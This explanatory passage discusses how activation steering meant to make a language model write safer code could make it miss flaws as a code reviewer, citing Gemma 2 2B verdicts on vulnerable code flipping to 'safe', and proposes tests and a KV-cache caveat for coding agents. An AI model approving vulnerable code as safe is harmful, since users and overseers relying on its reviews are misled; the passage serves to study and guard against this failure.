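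Steering that makes a model write safer code could make it worse at reviewing code. Suppose a model reviewing code computes its suspicion as `copy − check`, so an unchecked copy scores 1 − 0 = 1. Adding 1 along the `check` direction lowers the score to 0, and the model approves the code even though the flaw is still there. Something like this may have happened when researchers injected the average activation for safe code into Gemma 2 2B and many of its verdicts on vulnerable code changed to "safe".

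Raising a protective feature that represents a safeguard in the text could have a different effect from raising one that supports the model's own safe behaviour:

| Feature raised | Likely effect on a writer | Likely effect on a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "This code has a length check" | Might skip the check because one already seems to be there | Misses the flaw |
| "Add a length check" | Writes the check | Little change, or recommends a check |
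| "This code copies data of unknown length" | Might add a check | Flags more code, including safe code |
| "This code is vulnerable" | Might write more flaws, or might correct them | Flags more code, including safe code |

The risk in the first row applies even to a model that only writes code, because it reads its own unfinished code as it writes. A vector that makes the model represent the check as already present could stop it from writing one. Averages over complete safe programs probably mix the first two features, since those programs contain both the finished check and the tokens just before it. Taking the difference only at those earlier tokens might isolate the second feature better.

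Developers could test a vector on both writing and reviewing code. They would count how many necessary checks the steered model writes, then have it review matched functions with and without a check. A good vector for writing should increase the number of necessary checks without making the model miss more flaws in review. Developers should also measure false alarms on the functions with checks, because a model could avoid missing flaws by flagging every function.

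This matters more for coding agents, since the same model often writes and reviews a program in one conversation. Switching off the vector before the review isn't enough, because models normally store the keys and values they computed for earlier tokens, and attention would still use those computed while the vector was on. The reviewer should process the finished code again from the beginning, without steering.
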